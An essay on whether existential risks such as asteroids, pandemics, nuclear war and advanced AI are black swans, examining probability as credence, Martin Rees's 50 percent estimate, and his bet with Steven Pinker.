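# Are existential risks black swans? Judging the probability of a catastrophe this century

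## Existential risk, black swans and the two questions

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential, and an existential risk is the chance of one. Candidates include asteroid impacts, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence, and a small academic field has developed over the last two decades to study how likely they are. Many people call such events black swans, a term from the author Nassim Nicholas Taleb, and assume that nobody can judge their probability. Others reply that scientists foresaw several of these events long ago and know roughly how often some of them occur. Much of this disagreement comes from people using the same words for different things.

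### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the field its basic definition in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which sorts risks by scope (one person, a local group or all of humankind) and by intensity. Harm is endurable if the victims can recover from it and terminal if it kills or permanently cripples them. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. An existential risk is one that is both global and terminal. Bostrom treats probability as a separate dimension, so the definition doesn't require an existential risk to be improbable.

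Human extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe. Bostrom also counts a world government so stable that it stops human progress forever.

A global catastrophe does serious damage worldwide but leaves recovery possible. Some writers use the term more broadly and treat extinction as its extreme case. Researchers have not agreed on how much damage qualifies. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review, cites one proposed threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of deaths amounting to a tenth of the world's population. The 1918 influenza killed between 17 million and 100 million people, or 1 to 5 percent of humanity, so it meets the first threshold but not the second.

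Nuclear war shows how the three terms differ. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests, and ÓhÉigeartaigh reports one team's estimate that over 5 billion people could die after a war between Russia and the United States. (A rival team expects much less soot and a milder outcome.) If the first estimate is right, about three billion people would survive, so the war would be a global catastrophe on any of these thresholds but not extinction. Whether it was an existential catastrophe would depend on what the survivors' descendants managed to do. Bostrom raises the possibility that they could never rebuild, because earlier generations had already dug up the coal, oil and minerals that are easy to reach. The war would then have been existential, but it would not have been if they rebuilt within five centuries. The death toll would be the same either way, and people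 living in the first decades after the war could not tell whether it had been existential.

The astronomer Martin Rees and Bostrom give probabilities for different events, so their figures aren't rival estimates. Rees puts the probability of a civilisational setback this century at about 50 percent. By a setback he means damage comparable to a major nuclear war but short of extinction. Bostrom thinks the probability of existential disaster is at least 25 percent, but he attaches no fixed period to it.

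### What Taleb meant by a black swan

People in the Old World were sure that all swans were white until Europeans reached Australia and saw black ones. *Prologue to The Black Swan* (Taleb, 2007) uses the bird as a metaphor for events with three attributes. Such an event lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility. It has an extreme impact. After it happens, people invent explanations that make it seem predictable. Taleb's examples include the First World War, the fall of the Soviet bloc and the attacks of September 11, 2001.

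Taleb also defines a black swan relative to an observer. In a footnote to the annotated text of the prologue, *On the Plumage of Birds*, he calls it a severe mistake to look for an "objective Black Swan", one that would be a black swan for everybody. The September 11 attacks were a black swan for the victims but not for the men who planned them. Anyone who calls a hazard a black swan therefore has to say for whom.

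The attribute of hindsight doesn't fit existential catastrophe well, because after an extinction nobody is left to explain why it was bound to happen. This may matter little. *An ontological investigation of unimaginable events* (2018), which tries to put Taleb's idea into formal logic, leaves hindsight out of the definition as inessential. Most of the dispute about existential risk concerns the requirement that the event be unexpected.

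Writers use "black swan" in different senses. In the strict sense, it is something the observer did not foresee. The economist John Kay (2020), in *Coronavirus*, equates black swans with "unknown unknowns", the possibilities that are on nobody's list. *An ontological investigation* is stricter still, and requires that the observer could not even imagine the event. For events that are merely unlikely, *Computer-Suported Risk Identification for the Holistic Management of Risks* (2015) uses Taleb's term "grey swan". A grey swan is hard to anticipate because it is improbable, whereas no one can anticipate a black swan even in principle. Taleb also describes white swans, events that are only a matter of time, such as the collapse of a weak bridge when heavy trucks are already on the road towards it.

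In the loose sense, a black swan is any rare event that does enormous harm, whether or not anyone predicted it. In *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, a paper on AI safety, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) started from roughly this meaning and complained that their field had no comprehensive definition. In *Coronavirus is significant, but is it a true black swan event?*, McGillivray (2020) observed that it had become fashionable to apply the label to almost any improbable, high-impact event. He thought this was dangerous because people who believe pandemics are astronomically rare will not prepare for another, and because it gives officials an excuse for having failed to prepare.

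The two senses came into public conflict over COVID-19. Taleb told Bloomberg that the pandemic was a white swan and that the mislabelling irritated him, according to Mothership's *Black Swan author Nassim Taleb says Covid-19 pandemic not Black Swan event* (2020). He and others had warned of such a pandemic. According to *The Pandemic Isn’t a Black Swan but a Portent*, he had never meant the term as "a cliché for any bad thing that surprises us." But his 2007 prologue lists epidemics, along with fads and fashions, among things that "follow these Black Swan dynamics", so a reader could understandably count pandemics as black swans.

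*Quantifying the Unexpected* (2022), one attempt to settle the matter with numbers, uses a statistical criterion to sort extreme events into white, grey and black. It reasons that an event drawn from a known power law (a distribution in which huge events are rare but not vanishingly so) is no longer totally unexpected. By that criterion, the First World War and September 11 are black when measured by casualties, while the stock market crash of 1987, one of Taleb's own examples, is grey.

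Whether existential risks are black swans depends almost entirely on which sense of the term is used. In the loose sense, a black swan is a rare and terrible event. The claim is then close to true by definition, at least for anyone who thinks existential catastrophes improbable, and it implies nothing about whether people can estimate them. In the strict sense, a black swan is an event nobody could see coming. That makes the claim substantial, and doubtful for any hazard that already has a research literature. It is a mistake to establish that these events are rare and terrible and then conclude that nobody could see them coming.

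### Probability as frequency and as credence

"Probability" has two senses as well. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, set them out before surveying the field's methods. A frequency is how often an event of some kind happens over many repetitions or a long record. A credence is a degree of belief. A person begins with a prior, the probability she gives a hypothesis before seeing some piece of evidence, and revises it by Bayes' theorem:

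P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior for the hypothesis H, P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence E if H were true, P(E) is the overall probability of E, and P(H | E) is the credence she ought to have in H after seeing E.

Bostrom cites an estimate that an asteroid at least 1 km across hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years. If that frequency is treated as a constant annual rate r, the chance of at least one impact in T years is 1 − e^(−rT), or about 1 in 5,000 for a century. Astronomers have since worked out the paths of 95 percent of the asteroids of that size. Suppose that none of those is on course to hit the Earth this century. Any impact would then have to come from the untracked 5 percent, so P(E | H) is about 0.05, while P(E) is very nearly 1. The credence falls to about 1 in 100,000 because people know more about this particular century, although the long-run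 frequency of impacts is the same. This is only a rough check, but the result is close to the 1 in 120,000 that ÓhÉigeartaigh quotes for the coming century from the philosopher Toby Ord.

Human extinction has no such frequency to start from, because it has never happened and can happen only once. According to a comparative table in *Probability interpretations*, a single case has no probability on the frequency view but can have one on the degree-of-belief view. The table also lists a "propensity" view, on which a single event can have a physical tendency to occur, but marks the concept as disputed. Even if extinction does have a propensity, nobody can measure it directly, so anyone who states a value for it is reporting a credence. A probability of extinction is therefore a credence even when it is based partly on frequencies, as it is for asteroids. The record of impacts gives a rate for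 impacts, but someone still has to judge whether an impact would kill everyone.

Bostrom's earliest example of a man-made existential risk shows how far a credence can be from the physical facts. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because, given what people knew at the time, there was some probability of disaster, and people can only act on what they know.

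Beard and colleagues point out that a person who states a credence has to give reasons for it, which others can then attack or improve, so it is more than whatever that person happens to feel. But they concede that a poor prior is a bigger problem here than in most sciences, where enough evidence accumulates to outweigh it. Evidence about existential catastrophe is sparse, so the prior continues to affect the estimate.

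### The argument against intuition, and the reply

The case that human intuition cannot assess these events runs as follows.

1. Existential catastrophes are very rare or have never happened.
2. People train their intuition about danger on events that happen often and that soon show them whether they judged well.
3. Intuition trained in this way is no reliable guide to events of a very different kind.
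4. Therefore intuition cannot assess the probability of an existential catastrophe.

ÓhÉigeartaigh's review supports the premise about rarity with a similar claim, that extinction would take events that have been historically very improbable or are unprecedented. Bostrom supplies the premise about training. People have learned by trial and error to cope with dangerous animals, poisonous foods, car accidents, earthquakes, epidemics and wars, which have all struck many times, but they have had no such chance to learn from human extinction.

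The third premise usually goes unstated. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein 2009) provides its best support. Gary Klein had spent much of his career studying the successes of expert intuition, and Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his studying its failures. They expected to disagree, but they agreed that intuition can be trusted when the environment is predictable enough to contain regularities and the person has an adequate opportunity to learn them. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some could spot a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, at first without being able to say how. By contrast, when Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure he could tell who would do well, but statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. He still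 felt certain after seeing the statistics, which makes it hard to defend an intuition about extinction by saying how strong it is.

Someone could still dispute the third premise by arguing that good intuition about wars or epidemics carries over to much larger ones. Bostrom warns against moving too quickly from biases about personal risks to conclusions about existential ones. The argument also doesn't establish the direction of the error, so an untrained estimate of the risk might be far too high or far too low.

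The reply goes after the label.

1. A black swan, in the strict sense, is an event to whose possibility nothing in the past convincingly points.
2. For some existential hazards the past does point to the possibility, and for a few of them it also supplies a rate.
3. Therefore some existential risks are not black swans.
4. Therefore the unpredictability of black swans is no reason to give up on estimating those risks.

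Asteroids are the clearest example of a foreseen danger, since the impact 66 million years ago left a crater and is the leading explanation for a mass extinction. Taleb himself has supplied another. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC and concluded that pandemics are a potentially existential risk, and that this risk is finite and can be modelled statistically. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the data and found the evidence for their proposed distribution inconclusive, but this dispute is about the size of a foreseen danger.

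The reply covers only "some" risks, and that qualification is necessary. Bostrom's list of ways for humanity to end includes "something unforeseen" because, he argues, it would be foolish to think people had already imagined every serious danger. Anything under that entry is a black swan in the strict sense. Whether the reply covers a named hazard has to be settled case by case.

### Two questions

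The argument that intuition is a poor guide and the reply that some of the hazards are foreseeable can both be sound, because intuition can fail even when a hazard is foreseeable. A person may know that asteroids exist but have no feel for the difference between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 100,000.

The two questions are whether intuition fails on existential risks and whether any method does better. People often treat a yes to the first as if it also answered the second. Some conclude that estimating is hopeless, while others conclude that the experts' calculations must be an improvement.

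Neither conclusion follows, as an example from Kahneman and Klein's article shows. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with those from simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study. But the forecasts concerned things like success at college or a patient's relapse, where researchers could check both the judges and the formulas against what had happened, and nobody can check a formula for extinction that way. Beard and colleagues, who collected 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of hazard, found that every method had advantages and drawbacks and that none was best for all purposes. They also found researchers still relying on poorly made estimates when sounder ones existed.

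In the prologue to *The Black Swan*, Taleb advises people to adjust to the existence of black swans instead of naively trying to predict them, and to make themselves robust against the bad ones. It is hard to see what else anyone could do about dangers nobody has foreseen. But the advice is harder to follow without numbers when the hazards are known, because money spent on tracking asteroids can't be spent on vaccines, and whoever divides the budget is acting on some view of which danger is more likely. Beard and colleagues similarly say that setting priorities among existential risks requires quantifying them.

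## Fix the outcome and the period: Martin Rees's 50 percent

Anyone who uses a probability to divide a budget needs to know what it is a probability of. Before giving a number, the estimator therefore has to name the outcome, give the date by which it must happen, and say what she assumes governments will do in the meantime. Otherwise, two people can accept the same figure and expect quite different futures.

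Martin Rees's 50 percent is a good case to practise on because it is famous and often misquoted. Rees, a cosmologist, was Britain's Astronomer Royal when he published *Our Final Century* in 2003 (*Our Final Hour* in the American edition). In 2012 he co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge.

### What Rees said would happen

*A darker future for our pale blue dot* (Tickell, 2003), a review of Rees's book, quotes its key sentence, which gives "our present civilisation on earth" odds of "no better than 50-50" of lasting out the century. The deadline is clear, and the number is an upper limit on the odds of survival. The outcome is vaguer than it looks, because a civilisation can end without anything close to human extinction. Tickell counts about 30 urban societies since the last ice age, and humanity has outlived all of them except the present one.

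Rees described the claim differently in Vision's *Our Fragile Future*, an interview about the book, where he gave a 50 percent chance that civilisation would suffer a setback "as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war" in the coming century. That is a different event, because a civilisation can survive a severe setback. Rees has remarked that plague killed a third of the population in the Middle Ages and the rest carried on as before.

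The possible outcomes fit inside one another. Extinction would end civilisation, and the violent end of civilisation would be a setback at least as bad as a nuclear war. So

P(extinction) ≤ P(civilisation ends in disaster) ≤ P(setback as bad as a nuclear war)

If 50 percent is the chance that civilisation ends, the chance of a setback must be at least as high and could be much higher. If it is the chance of a setback, the chance that civilisation ends could be far below 50 percent. Rees gave the same number for both, so he probably didn't intend a sharp distinction between them.

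In June 2017, in *X-Risks and Human Destiny*, Hulme asked Rees what the calculation was based on. "Well, we can't really calculate it," Rees replied, but he would put the risk of a "very severe setback to our civilization" by the end of the century at 50 percent or more. The figure is therefore a credence, and Rees has always presented it as one. He had also dropped the 2003 comparison with nuclear war, which left the threshold looser, and the period was now about 14 years shorter.

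Rees doesn't say which policies he assumed in giving his estimate. He told Hulme that controlling new biotechnology worldwide was as hopeless as enforcing drug or tax laws worldwide, so he presumably expects governments to regulate and mostly fail. Tickell thought 50-50 too gloomy because he had more faith in "human ingenuity and good sense", at least once people recognised the problems. The two men may have disagreed less about the dangers than about how people would respond to them. Rees could have made this clear by stating what he assumed about policy.

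A version that could be scored might read: if governments keep roughly their present policies, an event or linked series of events between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2100 will kill at least a tenth of the world's population within five years. These thresholds are only an illustration, and any precise version would change Rees's claim a little. This one leaves out some of what he fears. He told Hulme that a pandemic with a casualty rate of one in a thousand could overwhelm hospitals and cause severe social breakdown, certainly in the United States. (COVID-19 has since killed more than one in a thousand Americans without causing such a breakdown, which suggests that he underrated how much strain a rich society can take.) His main concern is how well institutions hold up, which a death toll measures badly.

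### How it became a chance of extinction

The misreading began on the cover. According to Tickell, the title lost its original question mark, and the British edition carried the subtitle "The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival". He blamed the publishers, who he thought wanted to frighten readers. A reader who saw only the cover would reasonably conclude that Rees gave the species an even chance of survival.

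Vision's interviewer made the same slip a few minutes after Rees had explained himself. The interviewer called "odds of survival of around 50-50" horrendous and asked whether many scientists would agree. Rees answered that he meant the survival of civilisation and thought it unlikely that everyone would be wiped out. In 2017 Vision's publisher, Hulme, repeated the slip when he began a question by telling Rees he had given "us" a 50-50 chance of making it to the end of the century.

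Undark's *On Humanity's Tenuous Future*, an interview from about 15 years after the book, says in its introduction that Rees had given humanity only a marginal chance of surviving the century. In his first answer, Rees says it's "most unlikely that our species would be wiped out" but that civilisation will be lucky to avoid major setbacks. The book's estimate also appears in an encyclopedia as a roughly 50 percent probability of extinction.

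Rees has put no number on "most unlikely". If it means 5 percent or less, the misquotation overstates his estimate of extinction at least tenfold. It also makes him look twice as pessimistic as Bostrom, who gives existential disaster a probability of at least 25 percent, though Rees may be the more hopeful of the two. How hopeful he is depends on how many setbacks would be permanent, which he hasn't estimated.

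### Why he expects trouble

Rees set out his main reason in an article published shortly before the book. In the twentieth century, only the few people who controlled the superpowers' nuclear weapons could cause destruction on the largest scale. He thought new technology might give ordinary citizens similar power. If millions of people could each set off a doomsday machine, one irrational act or one mistake would be enough.

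He doubted that the world could ever reach that extreme, because such a world might be too unstable to arise. He expected instead that, long before that point, millions of people would each be able to cause harm on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks of the day, without an organisation behind them. The attacks would keep coming, the media would amplify the fear, and everyone would know that nobody could prevent the next one, until society "corrodes and regresses". Civilisation could fail in this way without any single event as large as a nuclear war.

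The argument has a simple mathematical core. Suppose N people have the means to cause a disaster and each has an independent chance p of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With a million such people and a p of 1 in 140 million, this comes to about 0.7 percent a year, roughly the rate Rees's 50 percent requires. The total risk can therefore be alarming even if almost everyone is harmless. But the argument's weakness is that it needs a very large N for a very destructive technology, and Rees offers no measurement of either N or p.

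Another of his reasons is that supply chains and communications now link the whole world, so a disaster in one region can spread in a way it could not in earlier centuries. The demands of 9 or 10 billion people on the planet could also cause a setback, though in 2017 he thought misuse of technology, "by error or by design", was a more likely cause. He told Vision that the end of the Cold War had made an all-out nuclear exchange less likely and a regional one more likely, and that a standoff as serious as the old one could return within a hundred years.

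His worries have stayed much the same. On the podcast Keen On America, recorded after Geoffrey Hinton won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, Rees judged the prospect of a catastrophe in the next 10 or 20 years to be "perhaps higher than it's ever been". He was very sceptical that artificial intelligence would take over. He was more afraid of engineered pathogens and of the failure of the networks that run electricity and the internet, after which he thought society could collapse within two or three days. He named the same two dangers in Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (June 2026), and pointed out that inspectors can detect someone building a nuclear weapon but not a lone person making a pathogen in a laboratory. He did not repeat or revise the 50 percent in either place. His judgment on the podcast covers a different period and gives no number,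 so nobody can check it against the earlier estimate.

### From a century to a year

People can compare estimates for different periods only after converting them to a common one. Turning round the formula already used for asteroid impacts, P = 1 − e^(−rT), gives the constant annual rate r that lies behind a probability P over T years:

r = −ln(1 − P) / T

For Rees, P is 0.5. From the start of 2004 to the end of 2100 is 97 years, so r is 0.693 / 97, or about 0.71 percent a year. Dividing 50 by 97 gives 0.52 percent, which would produce only a 39 percent chance over the whole period. That rate is too low because a later year can bring the first setback only if all the earlier years passed without one.

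The same rate over the 74 years from 2027 to 2100 gives

1 − e^(−0.00715 × 74) ≈ 0.41

So a person who accepted Rees's figure in 2003, and who thinks the rate has been constant and nothing since then counts as a setback, should now say about 41 percent. The figure falls because fewer years are left, even if the world is no safer. Someone could argue that COVID-19 was a "very severe setback", though it was plainly not as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, and so reject the assumption that there has been no setback since 2003.

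Twenty-three years without such a disaster are very weak evidence against Rees. At his rate, the chance of avoiding one for that long was about 85 percent, compared with about 99 percent for a sceptic who put the risk over the whole 97 years at 5 percent. By Bayes' theorem, a reader who began with equal confidence in the two views would now have 46 percent confidence in Rees's and 54 percent in the sceptic's.

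The rate can also change over time, and Rees's own reasons imply that it does. If the danger comes from the number of people who can misuse a technology, it should grow as the technology spreads. Better vaccines or stricter laboratory security would lower the rate, and a new Cold War would raise it, perhaps suddenly. When the rate changes, the sum of the rates for all the years replaces the product rT in the formula. For a 50 percent chance, that sum has to be 0.693, but it can be spread over the years in any pattern. The table compares a constant rate with a straight-line rise from zero at the start of 2004 and a straight-line fall to zero at the end of 2100.

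| Path of the rate | Chance of a setback, 2004–2026 | Chance for 2027–2100, if none has happened yet |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 15% | 41% |
| Rising from zero | 4% | 48% |
| Falling to zero | 25% | 33% |

All three paths give a 50 percent chance for the full period. Rees's 2017 figure of "at least" 50 percent fits the rising path best. By the middle of that year, the chance for the rest of the century would have fallen to 45 percent at a constant rate, but only to 49 percent on the rising path.

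Policy assumptions matter as much as the shape of the path. If new safeguards halved the constant rate from 2027, the remaining chance would drop from 41 to 23 percent. An estimate given without its policy assumptions could mean either figure.

### The bet with Steven Pinker

Rees also made a much narrower forecast, with a deadline soon enough for people to see how it turned out. On Long Bets, a website where people stake money on public predictions, he predicted that a single case of bioterror or bioerror would cause a million casualties within a six-month period beginning before the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard, bet against him. Long Now, the foundation behind the site, lists the bet as running from 2017 to 2020 with a stake of $400.

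Rees's reasons were those of the book. He expected that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe, and he thought regulation would restrain them about as well as drug laws restrain drug users. Pinker replied that the odds are against any extreme and specific kind of event that has never happened before. The precedents were small. A cult in Oregon had poisoned 751 people and killed none, the anthrax letters of 2001 had killed five, and a leak of anthrax from a Soviet weapons programme had killed 66. He also thought that few people want senseless destruction and that only a fraction of those have the skill and discipline to engineer a superbug. In terms of the formula above, he was arguing that N and p are both tiny. (He had a wider complaint as well, that people take prophets of doom too seriously.)

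The bet is weaker evidence of the two men's probabilities than it might appear. Gwern's *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* explains that the site allows only even odds and sends the winnings to charity. At those odds, Pinker could sensibly have taken his side whether he thought the event 40 percent likely or one in a thousand. Rees "fervently hoped to lose".

COVID-19 then easily passed a million casualties. *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), an article the two men wrote together, describes how this affected their bet. The bet excluded natural pandemics, and Pinker would not have accepted it otherwise, so the result depended on where the virus had come from. Pinker had won if it had passed to humans from an animal, and Rees had won if it had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin, but the two men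 agreed at once to wait for better evidence because they didn't think anyone could dismiss a leak. By June they were writing that the question might never be settled, because the science was uncertain and the Chinese authorities were secretive.

The terms of the wager specified which health bodies' casualty figures to use, and that the count should ideally include people who needed hospital treatment, but they had no comparable test for the cause. Pinker (2024), in *Betting men*, a letter to the *Spectator*, admits that neither man had foreseen such a causally ambiguous event, and calls the wager "too-vague-to-settle".

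In 2022 Rees and Pinker adopted a substitute. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both, Rees would win if two public health agencies from a list of 11 stated by the end of 2024 that the pandemic had more likely than not begun with a laboratory leak. The rule came from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. It was easy to apply, but it measured what agencies were willing to announce, so their silence counted in Pinker's favour. Ridley, who believes the virus did leak, went through the list a few weeks before the deadline. Most agencies had expressed no view, he thought the Chinese one would never accept a leak, and Public Health England no longer existed.

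Ridley also asked the two men what they believed. Rees thought the odds had tilted towards a laboratory origin. Pinker put the probability of a leak at 0.6, so he thought that on the facts he should probably have lost the bet, though he expected to win it.

The question, Metaculus' *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), closed with the answer No, so Pinker won under the rule the two men had agreed. It is unclear whether Long Bets has issued its own ruling. Pinker had conceded in his letter that winning would not resolve the scientific question, which remains open. Within weeks after the deadline, the CIA favored a laboratory origin with low confidence, based on new analysis rather than new evidence, though Fortune (2025) reported that the agency still considered both origins plausible. The CIA isn't a health agency, so its view would not have counted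 even if it had come in time. In an article in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*, scientists who advised the World Health Organization say their June 2025 report found that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, but did not settle the matter.

Along with the outcome, the deadline and the assumed policies, forecasters therefore need to specify who will decide whether the event happened, on what evidence, and what the verdict will be if that evidence never arrives. This default verdict can determine who wins, as it did here.

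Rees's forecast for the whole century would avoid the dispute about cause, because a setback counts whatever causes it. Its threshold is harder to judge, though. Health agencies can count a million casualties, but there is no agreed measure of "as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war", so two historians in 2101 could agree about everything that had happened since 2003 and still disagree about whether Rees's setback had occurred.

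## Decide which hazards are black swans

Once the outcome and the deadline are fixed, the estimator can list the hazards that might cause the outcome and choose a method for each. Different hazards need different methods because the evidence for them varies so much. Geologists can count craters to estimate how often asteroids hit the Earth, but there is no record of past takeovers by artificial intelligence. Asking which hazards are black swans is a good way to sort the list, once the estimator has specified whom the event would surprise.

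### Whose surprise counts

Taleb uses the example of a turkey to show that whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer. A farmer feeds the turkey every day, and each meal gives it more evidence that people mean it well, until the butcher arrives. The slaughter is a black swan for the turkey but not for the butcher, who expected it. Taleb advises against being the turkey, which in practice means finding out what better-informed people know about a hazard.

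Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, builds this relativity into the definition of a black swan, which is an extreme event that is surprising given what someone knows or believes. There are three types. An "unknown unknown" is an event nobody has thought of. An "unknown known" is unknown to the person assessing the risk but known to others, like the turkey's fate. The third type is an event that the assessor has thought of but dismissed as too improbable. Offshore Norge's *black swans*, an industry report to which Aven was a key contributor, also includes events that people had ignored.

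Haugen and Vinnem (2015) consider such wide definitions counterproductive for managing risk and would keep the term for unknown unknowns. They seem to be right when it comes to sorting hazards, because on the wide definition any disaster is a black swan if somebody was complacent enough beforehand. It is more useful to judge surprise by what the best-informed researchers of the day know. A danger that volcanologists know about would then not be a black swan, even if the finance ministry was unaware of it and needed to consult them.

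COVID-19 shows how much the label "black swan" depends on the observer. When Taleb called the pandemic a white swan, he added that companies had "no excuse" for being unprepared, according to Mothership. He had some right to say so. *Nassim Taleb says Covid-19 pademic is not a "black swan"* (2020) reports that his 2007 book had pointed to globalisation as a reason to expect a "very strange acute virus" to spread. He also said that he and others had urged governments to "kill it in the egg", and *The Pandemic Isn’t a Black Swan but a Portent* quotes him complaining that they "did not want to spend pennies in January". That warning is weaker evidence of foresight than the book, since the virus was already spreading by then.

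The pandemic still surprised many executives, so by Taleb's own rule it was a black swan for them. His irritation makes sense only if he thinks they should have known better. In Aven's terms, the pandemic was an unknown known, because epidemiologists expected one sooner or later and the executives hadn't asked them.

### Four questions to ask of each hazard

1. **Has anyone foreseen this kind of event?** A mention in fiction isn't enough, or fire-breathing dragons would count. Some evidence has to point to the possibility.
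2. **Are smaller events of the same kind on record?** Small epidemics tell researchers something about large ones. An accident in a particle collider that destroyed the planet would probably have no smaller version to learn from.
3. **Have researchers modelled the mechanism?** They should be able to work out how the event starts and does its damage, and to check at least part of the model against observations.
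4. **Is the rate stable?** A past frequency is a good guide only if the conditions that produce the event change slowly compared with the period of the forecast.

Whether a hazard is a black swan in the strict sense depends only on the answer to the question about foresight. The other three questions cover what evidence the estimator has. The answers in the table are judgments, and a specialist might change several of them.

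| Hazard | Foreseen? | Smaller events on record? | Mechanism modelled? | Stable rate? | Method that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rate from past impacts, corrected by tracking |
| Supereruptions | Yes | Yes | Partly | Roughly | Rate from the geological record, with a wide range |
| Natural pandemics | Yes | Yes, many | Partly | No | Distribution fitted to past outbreaks, or an adapted epidemic model |
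| Nuclear war | Yes | Two bombings in 1945, and near misses | Partly | No | Chain of steps or fault tree, plus expert judgment |
| Engineered pathogens | Yes | Few, and small | Partly | No | Chain of steps, plus structured expert judgment |
| Advanced AI | Yes | Failures, perhaps not of the same kind | Disputed | No | Structured expert judgment, with a chain of steps as a check |
| Causes nobody has thought of | No | Probably not | No | Unknown | An allowance added to the total |

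Asteroids meet all four criteria. Supereruptions come close, but their rate can be hard to measure even if it is roughly stable. Beard and colleagues report that writers on existential risk widely cite one estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt, but volcanologists often consider it pessimistic.

Natural pandemics have the fullest record of past events, but the risk has not been stable over time. Beard and colleagues cite the researcher David Manheim, who argues that air travel, crowded megacities and factory farming may have made the worst outbreaks more likely than history suggests. Better medicine has presumably made them less likely, so it is debatable whether the historical record understates or overstates today's risk.

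There is much less historical data on nuclear war and engineered pathogens. The attacks that Pinker cited in his bet with Rees had killed dozens of people at most, far fewer than a global catastrophe would. How often either hazard occurs depends on what governments and individuals decide to do, and on how many of them have the means.

Advanced AI has the weakest evidence of the named hazards. When Beard and colleagues surveyed the field in 2020, every source they found on the threat from AI relied at least partly on opinion. One researcher had compiled a history of AI failures but had not turned it into a probability. The philosopher Toby Ord, who has published estimates for many of these hazards, calls AI "the most speculative case for a major risk" in his book *The Precipice*, as quoted in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*. The same post acknowledges that some people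 find the arguments for human extinction by AI nearly decisive. AI is still not a black swan in the strict sense, because researchers have foreseen the danger and described it in detail, even though they disagree about how large it is.

The last row has "probably not" under smaller events because somebody would have noticed a danger that often produced small disasters, and it would no longer belong in that row. This isn't certain, because the danger might come from a technology that doesn't exist yet.

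Few people say explicitly that some existential risks are not black swans. Taleb comes closest, since he called COVID-19 a white swan and, in his paper with Cirillo, described pandemics as potentially existential. A *Sunday Times* interview with Rees, reproduced by CSER, the Cambridge centre he co-founded, is weaker evidence. It reports that an asteroid strike doesn't greatly worry him because "we know the odds and they are very long indeed", but the wording is the newspaper's and the passage doesn't mention swans.

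According to Servick's *'Black swans' and 'perfect storms' become lame excuses for bad risk management* (2012), the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell thinks that among disasters of all sizes, true black swans, events nobody could imagine because nothing like them had happened before, are extremely rare. In *On “Black Swans” and “Perfect Storms”* (2012), Paté-Cornell uses black swans to represent epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance, and perfect storms to represent aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance, as when several familiar misfortunes coincide. She complains that industry and government have used both as excuses to wait for an accident before doing anything about safety. PR Newswire's *Government, Industry Can Better Manage Risks Of Very Rare Catastrophic Events* (2012) gives the Deepwater Horizon oil rig accident as an example and quotes her alternative, "a systematic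 risk analysis anchored in history and fundamental knowledge".

### Gray rhinos and dragon kings

As an alternative to the black swan, Michele Wucker's 2016 book *The Gray Rhino* uses the rhino for a danger that is highly probable and very harmful, but neglected. The label can't help anyone estimate a hazard's probability, because they have to judge the hazard likely before applying it. Nuclear war, for example, is a gray rhino only if its annual rate is high, however little anyone has done to prevent it. The label does correct the assumption that a disaster nobody prepared for must have been hard to foresee.

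In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, Sornette (2009) makes a bolder claim, that some of the largest events, which he calls dragon kings, give warning. The sizes of many things, including earthquakes, wars and cities, roughly follow a power law. If a great earthquake is just a small one that didn't stop, nothing distinguishes it beforehand, so nobody can predict it. But Sornette thinks some extreme events have a mechanism of their own, usually a self-amplifying feedback, that makes them larger than the power law predicts. Paris, for example, is several times larger than the sizes of other French cities would suggest, which he attributes to centuries of centralised government.

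His arithmetic on stock market crashes shows what can go wrong when people extrapolate from small events. The Nasdaq index falls by 10 percent in a day about once in four years, or one trading day in a thousand. If daily falls were independent, three in a row would have a probability of

(1/1,000)³ = 1 in a billion

At 250 trading days a year, that is once in about 4 million years. Yet markets around the world have had many crashes at least that large within a few decades. The estimate is wrong because it assumes that daily losses are independent, but in a crash each day's losses cause more the next day.

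Sornette argues that such a system becomes unstable before it collapses, like a ruler balanced upright on a fingertip, and that the instability leaves measurable traces. In October 2007 he told a hedge fund conference that a bubble in Chinese shares would end in early 2008. About a month later the index fell by 20 percent, and it lost more than 65 percent over the following six months. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) also claims that his group gave advance warning of the 2006 peak in American house prices. The forecasters picked these successes themselves, so the examples don't show how often the method gives false alarms. Sornette also concedes that the method can predict the end of a bubble but not whether a crash will follow.

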